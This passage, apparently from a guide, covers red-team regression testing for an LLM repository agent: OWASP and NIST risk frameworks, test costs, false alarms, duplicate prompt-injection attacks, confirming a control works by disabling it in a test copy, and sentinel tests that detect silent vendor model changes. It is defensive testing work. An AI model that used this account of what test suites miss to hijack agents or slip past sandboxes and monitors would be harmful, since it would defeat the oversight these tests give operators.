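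The company could start with its own scripts and Promptfoo's five core risks, and add MiDojo once it has MCP servers to imitate. PyRIT or Inspect would suit a team that wants to write its own attack loops.

### What OWASP and NIST ask for

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks, has a Top 10 for language-model applications. It includes prompt injection, unsafe handling of the model's output, and excessive agency, which means giving a system more power than its task needs. OWASP also has a list of threats to agents, which MiDojo uses to label its attacks. A company can use these lists to find gaps in its test suite, such as a risk class with no test.

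NIST's AI Risk Management Framework divides risk management into four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. For the repository agent, governing includes deciding who may block a release, and mapping includes listing what the agent can read, change and send. Testing is part of measuring, and handling repairs and exceptions is part of managing.

The risk lists and the four functions don't specify how many runs the company should make or which failure rate is too high. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's survey is more specific about the process, calling for automated red-teaming in the build pipeline, with failures leading to changes in training, policies and the rules for tool calls. It also notes that few standard measures take the attacker into account, so a company that follows the guidance still has to set its own gates.

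### Cost, false alarms and stale tests

At the assumed prices, a nightly suite of 130 runs costs about $290, or $107,000 a year. If 90% of the text the model reads is repeated and the vendor charges a tenth of the usual price for that text, the yearly cost falls to about $30,000. The company can save more by running the whole suite only on nights when the snapshot has changed. It should reduce repeats of low-risk tests before cutting anything that protects a secret.

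False alarms can do more harm than the expense of running the tests. If 20 nightly comparisons each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one will go off on 64% of nights, and the people who receive the alarms will soon stop reading them. A rise in a failure rate should therefore start more test runs automatically, without alerting anyone. The system should alert someone only when there is hard evidence, such as a canary found outside the machine or a changed policy file.

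A regression suite also goes stale as it grows. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack, and that a larger collection may contain the same attack many times. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates by comparing hashes, but this misses near-duplicates, because two attacks that differ by one comma have different hashes. The company should group its attacks by how they work, report the number of groups, and move old variants that no longer succeed to the monthly run.

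A long series of passes may mean that the tests have stopped working. Once a month, the company can switch off one control, such as the sandbox, in a test copy of the system and see whether any test fails. If every test still passes, the suite wasn't checking that control.

### When the vendor changes the model unseen

*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) lists instability under change as a separate risk, to be tracked with regression tests and monitoring. A company can detect a new version if the model's identifier changes, but if the vendor alters the model behind the same identifier, the saved snapshot will look the same.

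The company can watch for this with a small set of *sentinel tests*, run every week with a frozen harness and fixed prompts. If nothing else has changed, a shift in the results suggests that the vendor has changed something. The best sentinels are attacks that succeed about half the time. A move from 50 successes in 100 runs to 70 is strong evidence of a change, since chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time, but a move from 0 successes to 3 would happen by chance about 25% of the time. An attack that always fails also can't show that the model has become more resistant.

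Sentinels can miss changes in behavior they don't cover. A shift in their results doesn't show whether the agent has become more dangerous on its real work, so it should trigger the same tests as a new model. The company can also ask its vendor for a dated model version and advance notice of changes, and put both in the contract. If the vendor won't agree, the agent needs tighter permissions, because the company can't know which model its last test result applies to.
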